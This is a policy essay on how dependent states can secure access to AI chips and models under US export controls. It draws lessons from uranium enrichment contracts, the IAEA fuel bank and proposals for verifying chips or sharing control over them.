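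By the early 1970s the United States was the only country selling uranium enrichment on a large scale, according to a 1975 report by the GAO, the audit agency of Congress. Britain and France could barely meet their own needs, but the Soviet Union had begun to offer Western Europe and Japan slightly lower prices. American policy was to charge foreign customers the same as domestic ones and to supply a reactor for its whole working life. The agreements promised "equitable access", which American officials told Congress and foreign governments meant first come, first served.

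### The closing of the order book in 1974

In May 1973 the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the three American enrichment plants, began requiring customers to sign contracts eight years before their first delivery. Those who needed first deliveries between mid-1978 and mid-1982 had until 30 June 1974. Western Europeans showed little interest until the last month, then sent in 33 requests, partly because the oil crisis had led them to expand their nuclear programmes.

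The plants could fuel power stations with a combined capacity of about 320,000 megawatts at most. Contracts already signed covered 273,000, and the waiting requests came to another 91,000:

273,000 + 91,000 − 320,000 = 44,000 megawatts too many

The commission stopped signing contracts in June, except for reactors in Egypt, Israel and Iran, countries to which President Nixon had recently made promises. It then dropped its first-come, first-served rule. That rule would have given Japan 25 of the 27 contracts it wanted and Western Europe one of its 33, so the commission moved five of Japan's to France, West Germany and Spain and a sixth to Puerto Rico. It favoured Mexico and Yugoslavia because of earlier American promises involving the IAEA.

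All 15 of the waiting American requests received firm contracts, compared with 33 of the 78 foreign ones. The other 45 foreign requests received contracts that would take effect only if regulators approved the reuse of plutonium as fuel. Nixon promised to supply these customers even without that approval, but GAO was unsure where the fuel would come from. The commission announced that it would take no more long-term orders and that private companies should build the next plants, though no company had made a firm commitment to do so.

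Equal access had been official policy for years, but it had never included a rule for dividing supply in a shortage. So officials made one up under diplomatic pressure, and their own country's customers did best. A promise of access to chips would have the same gap unless it included a rule, set in advance, for whose orders the supplier would cut and by how much.

European governments were planning their own enrichment plants before the closure. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands agreed in 1970 to enrich uranium together through Urenco, and France set up Eurodif with several partners in 1973. In March of that year, *International contracts on uranium enrichment*, a French atomic energy agency paper, argued that having a single supplier gave the contracts "a strong political character" and that customers should develop an alternative. GAO lists the firmness of the Urenco and Eurodif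 plans among the reasons Europeans were slow to sign American contracts. The closure proved the plans' supporters right and sent Urenco and Eurodif customers whom the United States had turned away. The lawyer Charles Montange is therefore only partly right when he writes, in *The Federal Uranium Enrichment Program and the Criteria and Full Cost Recovery* (1986), that the closure forced foreign governments to build competing plants.

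Owning part of a plant did not always secure its output. Iran bought into Eurodif under the Shah and lent $1 billion for the project. After the 1979 revolution, its new rulers cancelled their orders and later asked for their share of the fuel, which France refused to deliver. Iranian officials have cited this refusal ever since as a reason to enrich uranium at home.

### New conditions on old contracts

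India tested a nuclear device in May 1974, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Congress responded with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978. The act required countries without nuclear weapons to accept inspection of all their nuclear facilities before they could receive American fuel, even under supply agreements signed years earlier. In a 1963 agreement, the United States had promised India fuel for the Tarapur power station for thirty years. India refused to open its other facilities to inspection, and after a long dispute France took over the supply in 1982.

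The law also drove away customers who did not object to inspection. In May 1979 the Department of Energy (1979), which had inherited the enrichment plants, wrote to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which issued export licences. It reported that a West German utility had cancelled its American contract for the Philippsburg-2 reactor and would probably buy from Urenco. The utility had no complaint about quality or delivery, but it thought the new law made the timing of export licences too uncertain. The department had lost a second German contract in April and expected to lose two more, both for reactors that had been running for seven years and still needed fuel. NRC staff reported that Europeans saw American requirements as "erratic, disruptive and restrictive".

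The Department of Energy's own prices were also a problem, but it had a reason to emphasise licensing, which was the NRC's job. The government had expected far more reactors than utilities ever ordered, and had spent billions of dollars on capacity to fuel them. By 1985, according to Montange, plants outside the communist countries could produce nearly twice what customers needed, and the European enrichers charged less. GAO's *U.S. Nuclear Non-Proliferation Policy* (1980) concluded that nobody could determine how much business the United States had lost because of the policy itself.

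Even so, as the theory of hedging predicts, the German utilities left a supplier that had always delivered, because its government had shown that it could change the terms. The department proposed to fix this with a licence that would always run five years ahead, to match its contracts. A similar licence would suit AI chips well. A data centre in São Paulo could plan around a licence that covered its next two purchases, whereas under the rule of November 2026 it has to apply and wait.

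The United States eventually lost the position it had tried to protect. According to a recent GAO report, it no longer has a fully domestic enrichment capability. For years, its power companies bought much of their enriched uranium from Russia.

### A fuel bank in Kazakhstan

The IAEA got its own fuel stock in 2019, 66 years after Eisenhower's speech. It consists of 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium at the Ulba Metallurgical Plant in eastern Kazakhstan. According to the IAEA (2019), this is enough for about one complete core of a typical 1,000-megawatt reactor. A reactor usually replaces a third of its fuel at a time, so the stock could refuel one reactor about three times. Some 450 reactors were operating worldwide in 2019.

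The idea for the fuel bank came from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American charity. It offered $50 million from the investor Warren Buffett if the IAEA could raise another $100 million (Arms Control Association, 2015). The United States gave $49.5 million, and the European Union pledged up to €24.4 million, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *IAEA LEU Bank Donors*. Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates gave $10 million each and Norway $5 million. Kazakhstan gave $400,000 and hosts the bank. The money should fund the bank for at least twenty years.

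The IAEA's Director General decides whether to release fuel, using criteria that the agency's board approved beforehand:

- exceptional circumstances have disrupted the supply to a nuclear power station;
- the country cannot get fuel from the market, another government or anywhere else;
- the IAEA's latest inspection report found that the country had not diverted nuclear material;
- the board is not considering any problem with inspections there;
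- the country has an agreement that puts the fuel under IAEA inspection.

The country must pay the full cost of restocking the bank, may use the uranium only for power reactor fuel, and may not enrich it further or pass it on without the agency's consent.

Under these rules, the board does not vote on each request, so a supplier that has cut off a customer for political reasons cannot also vote to deny it fuel from the bank. But the supplier can still use the fourth condition to block access by persuading the board to take up a question about the customer country's inspections. The country is then ineligible for as long as the question stays open, even if it turns out to have done nothing wrong.

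According to The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel*, no country had asked for any fuel when the operator of the site in Kazakhstan last commented. This doesn't show whether the bank has failed or whether it reassures anyone, because the ordinary market has several sellers and has mostly kept working. In Physics Today's *IAEA launches fuel bank for low enriched uranium*, Sam Nunn, the former senator who led the project, said he hoped it would encourage countries not to enrich uranium for themselves. It can do this only for countries whose motive is fear of a cutoff, since the bank gives a government neither the option of a bomb nor the prestige of a national industry.

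Two other schemes work alongside the bank. Nuclear Engineering International reported that Russia keeps 120 tonnes of enriched uranium at Angarsk in Siberia and will sell it through the IAEA at the market price. A British-led scheme relies on a promise rather than a stockpile. Under the IAEA's published model agreement, the supplier's government undertakes not to interrupt enrichment for a named country, and to demand nothing beyond that country's international obligations and the supplier's published licensing standards.

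That last clause would be worth copying for chips. Washington could still refuse a licence, but only on grounds published beforehand. An unpublished letter like the one Anthropic received in June 2026 would break the agreement. But a government can publish new standards overnight, so the agreement should also fix the standards for some period, perhaps the length of the customer's contract.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

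The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued on 13 January 2025, a week before it left office, is the closest Washington has come to a worldwide allocation scheme for AI compute. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) presents it as a way to share the benefits of AI while keeping the largest training sites in the United States and closely allied countries. According to Zipp's *The Final Countdown* (2025), the rule exempted 18 allies and capped chip exports to about 150 other countries. Export licences for countries under an arms embargo were still presumed to be refused.

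| Route | Who could use it | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Ally exemption | Buyers in 18 countries, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan | None |
| Small orders | Buyers in the capped countries | About 1,700 H100s a year each |
| Country quota | Buyers in the capped countries, with a licence | About 50,000 H100s per country for 2025 to 2027 |
| National approved operator | Companies from anywhere except embargoed countries and Macau | Up to about 320,000 H100s per company in each country by the end of 2027 |
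| Universal approved operator | Companies from the United States and the exempt allies | At least 75% of their chips in those countries, and at most 7% in any other country |

BIS would presume approval until a country reached its quota and refuse everything afterwards. This gave dependent states a published figure for how much they could expect, which they have rarely had. But the quota was a maximum, and nobody had a duty to fill it. In a shortage, a country with an unused quota of 50,000 would have had no more claim to a chip than a German utility had to American uranium in 1974. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) also gave no figures beyond the first three years.

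The quotas did not depend on population. India and Malta each got about 50,000 H100s, or one chip for every 29,000 Indians and one for every 11 Maltese. The quotas also favoured American operators. An American company with a million chips had to keep half of them at home, but as a universal approved operator it could put 70,000 in Brazil, which is more than Brazil's whole quota and would not have counted against it. Brazil could therefore have hosted plenty of compute while Brazilian companies competed for the smaller part.

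Nvidia called the rule "misguided" and warned that it would push customers towards foreign suppliers. The European Commission objected that the list of allies split the single market. Ten EU members were on the list and seventeen were not, so a data centre in Germany could have bought chips freely while one in Poland would have needed a licence. The security argument for the split was that some countries enforced export rules better than others. That was a fair reason to ask more of Poland, but a cap was a crude way to do it, because Poland could not raise its quota much by improving enforcement alone.

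Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. On 13 May BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it, complaining that it burdened American companies and insulted dozens of friendly countries by putting them in a second tier. In January, Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025) had advised companies to prepare, because the concerns behind the rule would continue to motivate officials under President Trump. Although the law firm was wrong to expect the rule to last, it was roughly right about the concerns, since BIS imposed new licence requirements on Brazil and four Southeast Asian countries eighteen months later.

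For most of the capped countries, the rescission was good news at first because they could again buy chips without a licence. But they also lost the only published statement of how many chips Washington would let them have. The regulation was withdrawn within four months, so it was a poor guarantee for any finance ministry that had planned around the quota.

### Deals with the Gulf states and the exports programme

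Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates had needed licences for advanced chips since 2023, and they still needed them after the Diffusion Rule ended. President Trump was in Riyadh the day BIS abandoned the rule, and that week he announced separate agreements with both governments. According to press reports, the Emirates could receive up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, with a fifth going to the Emirati company G42 and the rest to American companies building data centres there. In return, the Emirates agreed to pay for data centres in the United States at least as powerful as those in the Emirates.

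The licences came more slowly. In November 2025, six months after the announcement, the Commerce Department let G42 and Humain, a Saudi state company, each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. G42's expected share was a fifth of 500,000 chips a year, or 100,000, so it had permission to buy about a third of one year's share.

Unlike a uniform quota, a bilateral deal can take account of what a country offers and how well it guards its chips. But it works best for rich countries. Kenya cannot finance a data centre in Texas, and the Emirati agreement does not show what Kenya would have to do to get the same treatment. The terms also depend on good relations between a few leaders, and a successor may not value them. The Shah's agreements with France and the United States seemed just as solid at the time, but they did not last.

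The American AI Exports Program, which President Trump created by executive order in July 2025, is open to more countries. Groups of American companies propose complete packages of chips, cloud services, models and applications for foreign buyers, and the government helps the packages it selects with loans, guarantees and diplomatic support. This resembles how Atoms for Peace worked in practice, with the United States supplying the whole technology and the customer growing used to it. The order sets out what American exporters can receive, but it gives foreign buyers no right to replacement chips, notice of a cutoff or equal treatment in a shortage. A buyer who has taken the whole package from one country would find a cutoff unusually hard to withstand.

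### "Trusted partners"

The order against Anthropic's models came three days before the G7 leaders met at Evian in France. Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026) reported that delegates at the opening dinner talked, mostly with US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, about an exemption for a limited number of "trusted partners". Reuters' diplomatic sources said these partners could be countries or companies. The exemption would have applied only to models, leaving the rules on chips unchanged.

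The Europeans wanted access partly for defence. Mythos is good at finding flaws in software, but no European bank had been able to use it to check its own systems. Ursula von der Leyen, the European Commission's president, told the summit that European and American financial systems were connected and that sharing the best models was in both sides' interest. Diplomats described the talks to The National as "delicate and evolving".

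President Macron said afterwards that he expected progress within weeks. In mid-July, however, *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026) still described the programme only as a reported initiative. In the meantime, the Commission's request for guaranteed access had failed in Washington. The return of access to Anthropic's models probably removed much of the urgency.

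The IAEA published the fuel bank's criteria first, and any member that meets them is eligible. At Evian, however, the governments discussed who might be on a list of trusted partners before anyone had said what a partner must do to join or what could get it removed. A bank in Frankfurt that got access through such a list would have to worry about losing it over a tariff dispute as well as over its own security.

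### Access in return for safety commitments

*Chips for Peace*, which the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe proposed in 2024, would set the criteria for access in advance. Its members, led by the United States and its allies, would commit to regulating advanced AI at home to reduce its dangers, sharing the benefits of safe AI with other countries, and working together, mainly through controls on chips and cloud services, to stop outsiders from undercutting them. A country that wanted chips would have to pass and enforce certain safety laws. As with nuclear fuel, the supplier would offer access in return for good behaviour that it could not otherwise demand.

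The proposal suits compute better than most nuclear comparisons because it also places obligations on the supplier. A promise to regulate American developers would signal commitment by requiring a sacrifice from the United States, but it would be the first part of the bargain to fail if a president decided that safety rules were slowing American companies. Members that had passed their own laws in return would then be like the countries that gave up nuclear weapons and have waited since 1970 for the nuclear powers to disarm.

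The 1978 law suggests a second danger. Congress had a good reason to want more inspection after the Indian test, and developers will certainly discover new risks in AI after any agreement is signed. Customers will hedge, as the German utilities did, if the supplier can add conditions whenever it sees a new risk, but without that power the agreement may soon permit something dangerous. A reasonable compromise would be to apply new conditions to new chips immediately and to existing services only after members had voted on them.

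Any such trade also needs an agreed way to judge whether a model is safe. The leaders at Evian agreed on sharing data and on common standards for evaluating AI models, so this may be easier to set up than the guarantee of supply.

### An international compute reserve

A compute reserve could copy the fuel bank more directly. It would run essential services, such as a hospital's diagnostic system or a tax office, for a country that had lost its usual supply. Suppose it had 100,000 H100-equivalents. That would be 0.5% of the 20 million that chip companies had sold by the end of 2025, and in a year it would provide:

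100,000 chips × 8,760 hours = 876 million chip-hours

If 100 countries shared the reserve equally, each could run 1,000 chips all year, which could keep many public services running but would not be enough to train a competitive model. The reserve would be more useful as insurance, because most members would not need it at the same time. If five countries lost their supply at once, each could have 20,000 chips.

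Buying chips and storing them for the reserve, as the IAEA did with uranium, would be a mistake because chips lose their value even if nobody uses them. Uranium in a sealed cylinder is as useful after twenty years as on the day it arrived, and the IAEA has little to do except guard it and have the cylinders recertified. Replacing the reserve's $3.4 billion of chips every four years, roughly when they stop being used for frontier training, would cost $850 million a year, compared with about $7.5 million a year for the fuel bank. Older chips can still run many models, so the reserve might keep them for six years or more, but it would still spend far more than the fuel bank does, on machines that mostly sat idle.

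A fixed stock would also shrink relative to need. The world's rated computing capacity recently grew 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, a reserve that began at 0.5% of the total would fall to 0.19% after one year and 0.07% after two.

Members would do better to buy rights to capacity. Cloud companies would keep their chips and rent them to ordinary customers, but would have to hand over an agreed amount of capacity when the reserve's director declared an emergency. They already do something technically similar when they sell spare capacity at a discount on condition that they can take it back within minutes. The reserve would improve as the companies replaced old chips, without having to buy anything itself. If the contract specified a share of each company's fleet, the reserve would also grow as the fleets grew.

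The price would depend on how often providers expected to hand over the chips. Suppose an H100-equivalent rents for $2 an hour and providers want a tenth of that to keep the right open. The reserve would then cost:

876 million chip-hours × $0.20 = about $175 million a year

Shared among 100 countries, that is $1.75 million each, plus the full rent for whatever they used. The fuel bank's rule that the user pays would discourage frivolous requests, but it would also be hard on the poorest members, who might need a loan.

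The fuel bank's other conditions carry over fairly easily. A country would have to show that it had lost its supply through no fault of its own and could not rent capacity elsewhere. It would have to use the chips for listed public services and allow checks on their use. An official should decide within days, using published criteria, because a hospital cannot wait for a board to meet. Members would also need models that they could run without anyone's permission, since spare chips would not have helped a customer that had lost only its access to Mythos.

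The hardest problem is that a right to Microsoft's or Google's capacity would not protect members against an order from the American government, though it would protect them against a fire, a bankruptcy or a price rise. The reserve would have to spread its contracts among providers in several countries. If American law reaches about 81% of the world's compute and China has another 10%, some 1.8 million H100-equivalents are left, and the reserve would need a right to about one in eighteen of them. Even those chips are subject to American export rules, so members should also ask Washington for a promise like the one in the British-led fuel agreement, that it will interrupt the reserve only on grounds it has already published.

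## Checking compliance and sharing technical control of chips

Any agreement over compute needs two kinds of verification, by inspection or technical means. One checks whether the users of chips are complying, for example whether a data centre in Thailand is training a larger model than the agreement allows. The other checks whether the dominant state is keeping its promise not to cut others off, since governments that rely on that promise need some way to confirm it.

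Researchers have focused mostly on whether chip users comply. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight detailed proposals for international AI agreements, and every policy it lists is a way to catch or stop users who break the limits. Four of the eight proposals include a kill switch, which would make it harder to check on the dominant state.

### Looking for a switch that may not exist

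Inspectors can look for signs that a user is secretly training a very large model, because this takes thousands of chips, a building and a great deal of electricity for months. It is even easier to detect when a dominant state openly breaks its promise to keep supplying a customer, because deliveries stop or the customer's account closes. But by then a customer such as a hospital has already lost its service. Customers want to know beforehand whether the state has kept a hidden way to disable their chips. Nobody can easily prove that it has not, because an inspector who finds nothing may have looked in the wrong place.

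*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a published design for an off-switch made of blocks of about 40,000 transistors each. The H100 has 80 billion transistors, so a single block would be about one two-millionth of the chip's total. The software a chip loads at startup also matters, because a later update can change what an inspector has approved.

On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to stay within American limits on chip exports to China. A backdoor is a hidden way to reach or control a device. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips, and American experts' claims that Nvidia could already locate its chips and shut them down remotely. It published no technical evidence. Nvidia denied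 the allegation, and a few days later its chief security officer wrote that the company's chips had no backdoors or kill switches and should never have them, because hackers could exploit them.

The Chinese government also wanted its companies to buy Chinese chips, so the summons is weak evidence that officials believed Nvidia's chips had a backdoor. But Nvidia's denial could not settle whether they did, because a company obeying a secret order would also deny it.

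Buyers can still reduce the uncertainty. Ansari argues that governance hardware should meet the standard of nuclear inspection, under which a party might manage to tamper with equipment but could not do so without leaving evidence. The same standard would suit a buyer's checks on the seller. Suppose someone had altered 1% of the chips in a large shipment. If the buyer chose 300 at random and took them apart, the chance of getting at least one altered chip would be:

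1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

Examining the sampled chips would destroy about $10 million of hardware at the H100's release price. It would help only if the examiners could recognise the alteration, and sampling adds nothing if the designer put the same feature in every chip. To find such a feature, buyers would need to see the design. Open-source designs already exist for the part of a chip that checks its software and guards its keys. If a chipmaker used one, foreign engineers would have to take much less on trust.

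A dependent state could also disconnect a data centre from the outside world for three months and see whether it kept working. If it did, the test would show that the chips did not need regular permission from abroad, but it could not rule out an off switch that nobody had used yet.

### Methods for checking users

Ansari reviewed 20 mechanisms for monitoring or controlling AI hardware and rated how close each is to being ready for use. "Near-term" mechanisms need engineering but no basic research. Those rated "requires R&D" are plausible but have no working prototype, and "speculative" ones have no clear path to being built. The ratings are one researcher's judgement of published work, and companies or intelligence agencies may be further ahead.

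| Method | What it measures | Who sees the result | What it costs in secrecy | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Which chips exist and who owns them | The registry's keeper and any government with access | The size of each owner's stock | Near-term |
| Operator reports | Chip-hours, power and network use | The cloud company, then a regulator | Customers' activity and sometimes their identity | Currently deployable |
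| On-site inspection | The chips present and how staff use them | The inspectors | Potentially anything in the building | Currently deployable |
| Location check | How far a chip can be from a known server | Whoever runs the servers | The location of data centres, including military ones | Near-term in software |
| Hardware attestation | Agreed facts about the work a chip has done | The verifier | Little beyond those facts, if the hardware is secure | Requires R&D |
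| Jointly signed licence | Whether enough parties approve the chip's use | The signatories | Whatever they ask to know before signing | Speculative |

#### Counting chips and reading operators' records

A registry would give each chip an identity number at the factory and record every sale, move and eventual destruction, much as nuclear inspectors account for uranium. New chips would be easier to register than existing ones because so few factories make them. Owners of existing chips would have to declare them, and public information would help to check their declarations. Koopmanschap and Barten note that Epoch AI has traced about 78% of the world's stock to the companies that own it. Another 6% or so belongs to Chinese owners, and the remaining 16% or so to smaller companies and unidentified owners.

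A registry does not show what the chips are doing. Cloud companies know much of this because they record chip-hours, power and network traffic to bill their customers. Software can use these records to tell AI training from other work. Ansari reports that such software was right 95% of the time across ten types of model in cooperative conditions.

That accuracy is less impressive when violations are rare. Suppose a provider runs 10,000 jobs, of which 100 are training runs that need approval, and the software is right 95% of the time about both kinds. It flags 95 of the 100 runs, but it also flags 495 of the other 9,900 jobs, so about five in six of its warnings are wrong. A regulator could reasonably use the warnings to decide where to send inspectors, but not to accuse anyone. The records also leave out companies and governments that run their own machines, unless a law requires them to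 report too.

#### Sending inspectors

Inspectors can count the chips in a building, compare the total with the registry and question the staff. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes placing inspectors inside AI laboratories as well as data centres, where they could direct AI agents to search company records for possible violations. It argues that, even without new chip technology, people with this much access would notice an unapproved training run.

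This is the strongest case for starting soon, but inspectors with this much access would also see trade secrets and perhaps military work. American companies would resist showing these to Chinese officials, and Chinese companies would resist showing theirs to American officials, so it matters a great deal who employs the inspectors. Inspection also takes a lot of labour. Ansari adds that the most demanding form, which combines surprise visits, destructive tests of sampled hardware and continuous monitoring for deception, is not yet feasible.

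If the inspectors remain unsure about a site, they can have its chips switched off and confirm that they stay off. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore think monitored sites are manageable. They expect the hardest task to be finding undeclared sites, because a small data centre looks much like any other building. This task gets harder as developers learn to train capable models with fewer chips.

#### Checking where a chip is

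In the leading method of location checking, a trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so the time taken sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

greatest distance = round-trip time in milliseconds × 300 km ÷ 2

If a server in Singapore gets an answer from a chip within 4 milliseconds, the chip is at most 600 kilometres away. It could be in Johor or Kuala Lumpur but not in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away, because an answer from there would take at least 25 milliseconds. A slow answer doesn't show that the chip is far away, since the network may be busy. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years.

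#### Letting the hardware report on itself

With attestation, a protected part of the chip records agreed facts about the chip's work and signs a statement that others can check. For example, a developer could show that a training run stayed below an agreed amount of computation without revealing the model or the data. Nvidia built such a protected area into the H100 to guard cloud customers' data. Frontier training runs use thousands of chips, but the H100's protected area does not yet work across many chips at once, according to Ansari.

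Researchers have also proposed that developers save snapshots of a model during training. An inspector could then rerun a few segments of the training and check whether the results matched. Another idea is a tamper-resistant counter on each chip that records how many operations the chip has performed. Both require R&D. Ansari cites estimates of 18 months to 4 years to develop such features in chips, and 4 more years before enough chips have them. Even if work had begun when the taxonomy appeared in April 2026, the features would not be widespread until some time between late 2031 and 2034. Ansari estimates that by 2032 to 2036, chipmaking may be too dispersed for a few governments to require these features.

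### The Chip Security Act

Congress has focused on checking where chips are located. Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, eleven weeks before China summoned Nvidia. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*.

The bill originally required exporters to be able to verify a chip's location. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) describes a looser requirement in the committee's version, which would let BIS ask for on-site audits, legal attestations or location trackers. It puts the cost to the government at $12 million by 2031, mostly for ten more BIS employees. Dependent states would give up more secrecy with trackers than with audits that they could attend.

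In early December 2026 congressional leaders agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence act, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported that the bill would make the Commerce Department require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. Neither the bill nor the defence act was law yet. In November, The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) had reported that the Trump administration was discussing the bill with lawmakers but had not endorsed it.

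Nvidia moved first, although an industry group it belongs to had called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips would have to install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track the location of processors for American government audits. Reporting a chip's location is different from disabling it, but Chinese officials who demanded an explanation in 2025 will probably feel vindicated.

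These checks could benefit dependent states. The original text of the *Chip Security Act* (2025), published by Rep. Huizenga's office, argued that better detection of smuggling could let more partners receive "streamlined and larger shipments". Accepting checks in return for such shipments would be a good trade for a country like Malaysia, which lacks its own records of chip imports, but the passage only expresses a hope and gives no country a right to the shipments. The checks are also one-sided, because they would show Washington where Malaysia's chips are without telling Malaysia anything about Washington's intentions. Sharing the results with the host government would place little burden on the United States and give Malaysian officials the information they have already asked for.

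### Keys held by several parties

An operating licence is a signed digital permit that a chip needs to keep working. When the licence expires, the chip stops or slows down, to 1% of its normal performance in one proposal that Ansari describes. Export controls mainly apply before chips are delivered or when their use changes, whereas an operating licence would let its issuer stop a chip at any time. If only the US government could sign licences, every other country would have good reason to refuse the hardware. Ansari thinks many states would find such a concentration of power unacceptable, however good the engineering.

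Sastry and colleagues discussed a possible answer, in which a chip or a training run needs the approval of several parties. Each holds a cryptographic key, and the hardware obeys only if enough of them sign. With *n* keys in total and *k* signatures required, a state that holds *h* keys can:

- act alone if h ≥ k;
- block everyone else if n − h < k.

Suppose there are five keys and disabling a group of chips takes three signatures. A state with two keys cannot disable the chips alone, because it is one signature short. It cannot block the other keyholders either, because they have three keys between them. With three keys it could do both. Changing the number of signatures shifts power between acting and blocking:

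| Signatures required, out of five | Keys needed to act alone | Keys needed to block the others |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 |

The number of signatures a dependent state should ask for depends on what the keyholders are signing. If there are five keys and an order to disable chips requires four signatures, users are protected because any two keyholders can block the order. But if the chips need signed renewals to keep running, the same rule would let a state with two keys shut them down by refusing to sign. Users are safer if renewals require fewer signatures, such as two, because a state would then need four keys to block them. They are safer still if the chips keep running by default and only an order to disable them needs signatures.

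The keyholders also have to be independent of one another. If the United States held two keys and an American company held a third, Washington might obtain the third signature with a court order. An ally that depends on American weapons might sign under pressure. A government counting another state's keys should therefore include those that state could plausibly command as well as those it holds.

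Ansari knows of no prototype, and nobody has worked out what should happen if a keyholder fails to respond. Shared keys also protect users only if nobody can disable the chips another way. The H100 accepts only software that carries an approved signature, so the right to sign updates would need to be shared too. Otherwise, one company could change the rules that the keyholders had agreed. A vote among keyholders also could not stop the United States from refusing to license the next generation of chips. Until somebody has built such a system and outsiders have tested it, a dependent state would do better to insist on chips that need no operating licence.

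### Halting production of chips that can train models

In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers proposed a check that depends less on watching what users do. Under their "hardwired pause", factories would switch from making chips that can train new frontier models to making inference-only chips, which can run existing models but are of no practical use for training new ones. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday explain the plan for general readers in *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*. They think the pause could last a decade or more, depending on how quickly training becomes more efficient.

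Training and inference use partly different operations, and the new chips would restrict those needed only for training. Some could have a single approved model built into their circuits. Owners would gradually retire their existing training chips, and in the meantime inspectors would check that nobody used them for a forbidden training run. In Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, Fithian said that OpenAI had probably needed more than 100,000 chips for four to six months to train GPT-6 Astra, its leading model. An operation of that size would be hard to disguise as ordinary business.

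Other plans would leave more training hardware in place. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes a ban on training runs above a set size, enforced by moving all large groups of chips into monitored data centres and tracking new chips from the factory. Inference on existing models would continue. The ban could start sooner because it needs no new type of chip. But *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) points out that if computing power keeps growing during a pause, a government that complies at first and cheats later can catch up with the frozen frontier more quickly, leaving the others less time to respond.

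Suppose a secret project with a fixed share of the world's compute would need twelve months to match the frontier. If total compute grew 2.6-fold a year, as it recently did, the same project would need:

12 ÷ 2.6 = 4.6 months if it started a year later

4.6 ÷ 2.6 = 1.8 months if it started after two years

Halting the production of training chips has an advantage over monitoring alone because it would remove this source of growth, though better training methods would still shorten the time.

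The plan's main weakness is that the United States and China would both have to want the pause. Its three authors concede, in the English version of their article in Mint, that either government might lose patience and that the pause could fail without a sufficiently complete count of existing training chips. They also warn that the companies that own today's best models could become privileged monopolists unless governments regulate them. Countries without a frontier developer could not produce one during the pause, so the American lead would have international approval.

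The pause would also spread control over supply more widely, because ASML and Zeiss, the German company that makes the mirrors for ASML's machines, would have to take part. But Holliday says that inference-only chips could accept only models that had passed a safety standard, and whoever set the standard would decide what a hospital in Nairobi could run. A chip with an approved model built into its circuits would protect the hospital better after delivery, because nobody could withdraw the model by closing an account. The hospital could keep using it during a dispute with Washington, for as long as the chip lasted.

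## How dependent states build alternatives

A model built into a chip could keep one hospital's AI working during a dispute with Washington. A government that expects more disputes has to protect whole industries, usually by paying for a second supplier, as Europeans did with Galileo, Ariane and Urenco.

### How control erodes

The process starts when a customer is cut off or threatened with a cutoff. Other customers then think a cutoff more likely, even if nobody threatened them, and some start paying for substitutes. Once the substitutes work, the next threat frightens fewer people. This can take years, so officials benefit from the threats they make and leave most of the damage to their successors.

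The speed depends on how much the substitute costs, how much a state gains from being on the common network, and how many states act together. A state does better to switch if:

p × L > C ÷ m + B

A state should switch to a substitute only if pL > C/m + B, where p is the chance of a cutoff, L the loss it would cause, C the cost of building the substitute, m the number of states sharing that cost equally, and B what each gives up by leaving the common network. Suppose L is 100, C is 60 and B is 5. A state acting alone should switch only if it puts the chance of a cutoff above 65%. The threshold falls to 20% for a group of four and 10% for a group of twelve. A threat that raised the perceived chance from 5% to 15% would therefore move the group of twelve but not the group of four. B also shrinks as others leave, so departures can be slow at first and then sudden.

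Most states reduce their dependence without ending it. Singh and Sengupta (2025), in *Sovereign AI*, model this choice as a level of openness between 0, where a country uses no foreign AI, and 1, where it is fully connected. The benefits of openness level off as it increases, but the risk keeps rising in proportion. In simplified notation, their model gives the best level as:

openness = b ÷ e − 1 ÷ k

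where b is the value the government puts on openness, e the cost it attaches to exposure, and k a measure of how early the benefits arrive. If b is 1 and k is 5, a threat that doubles e from 1 to 2 cuts the best level from 0.8 to 0.3. The numbers are only an illustration, but they show why a government might move much of its work to other suppliers after a single threat and still keep some of it where it was.

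### Telegraph cables

In the early 1890s, British companies owned about two-thirds of the world's undersea telegraph cables. Messages from Paris to Madagascar, or from Berlin to German East Africa, passed through British stations. When war with the Boer republics began in October 1899, Britain put censors in the stations at Aden and in South Africa and restricted coded messages. This delayed the telegrams of governments and merchants who had no part in the war.

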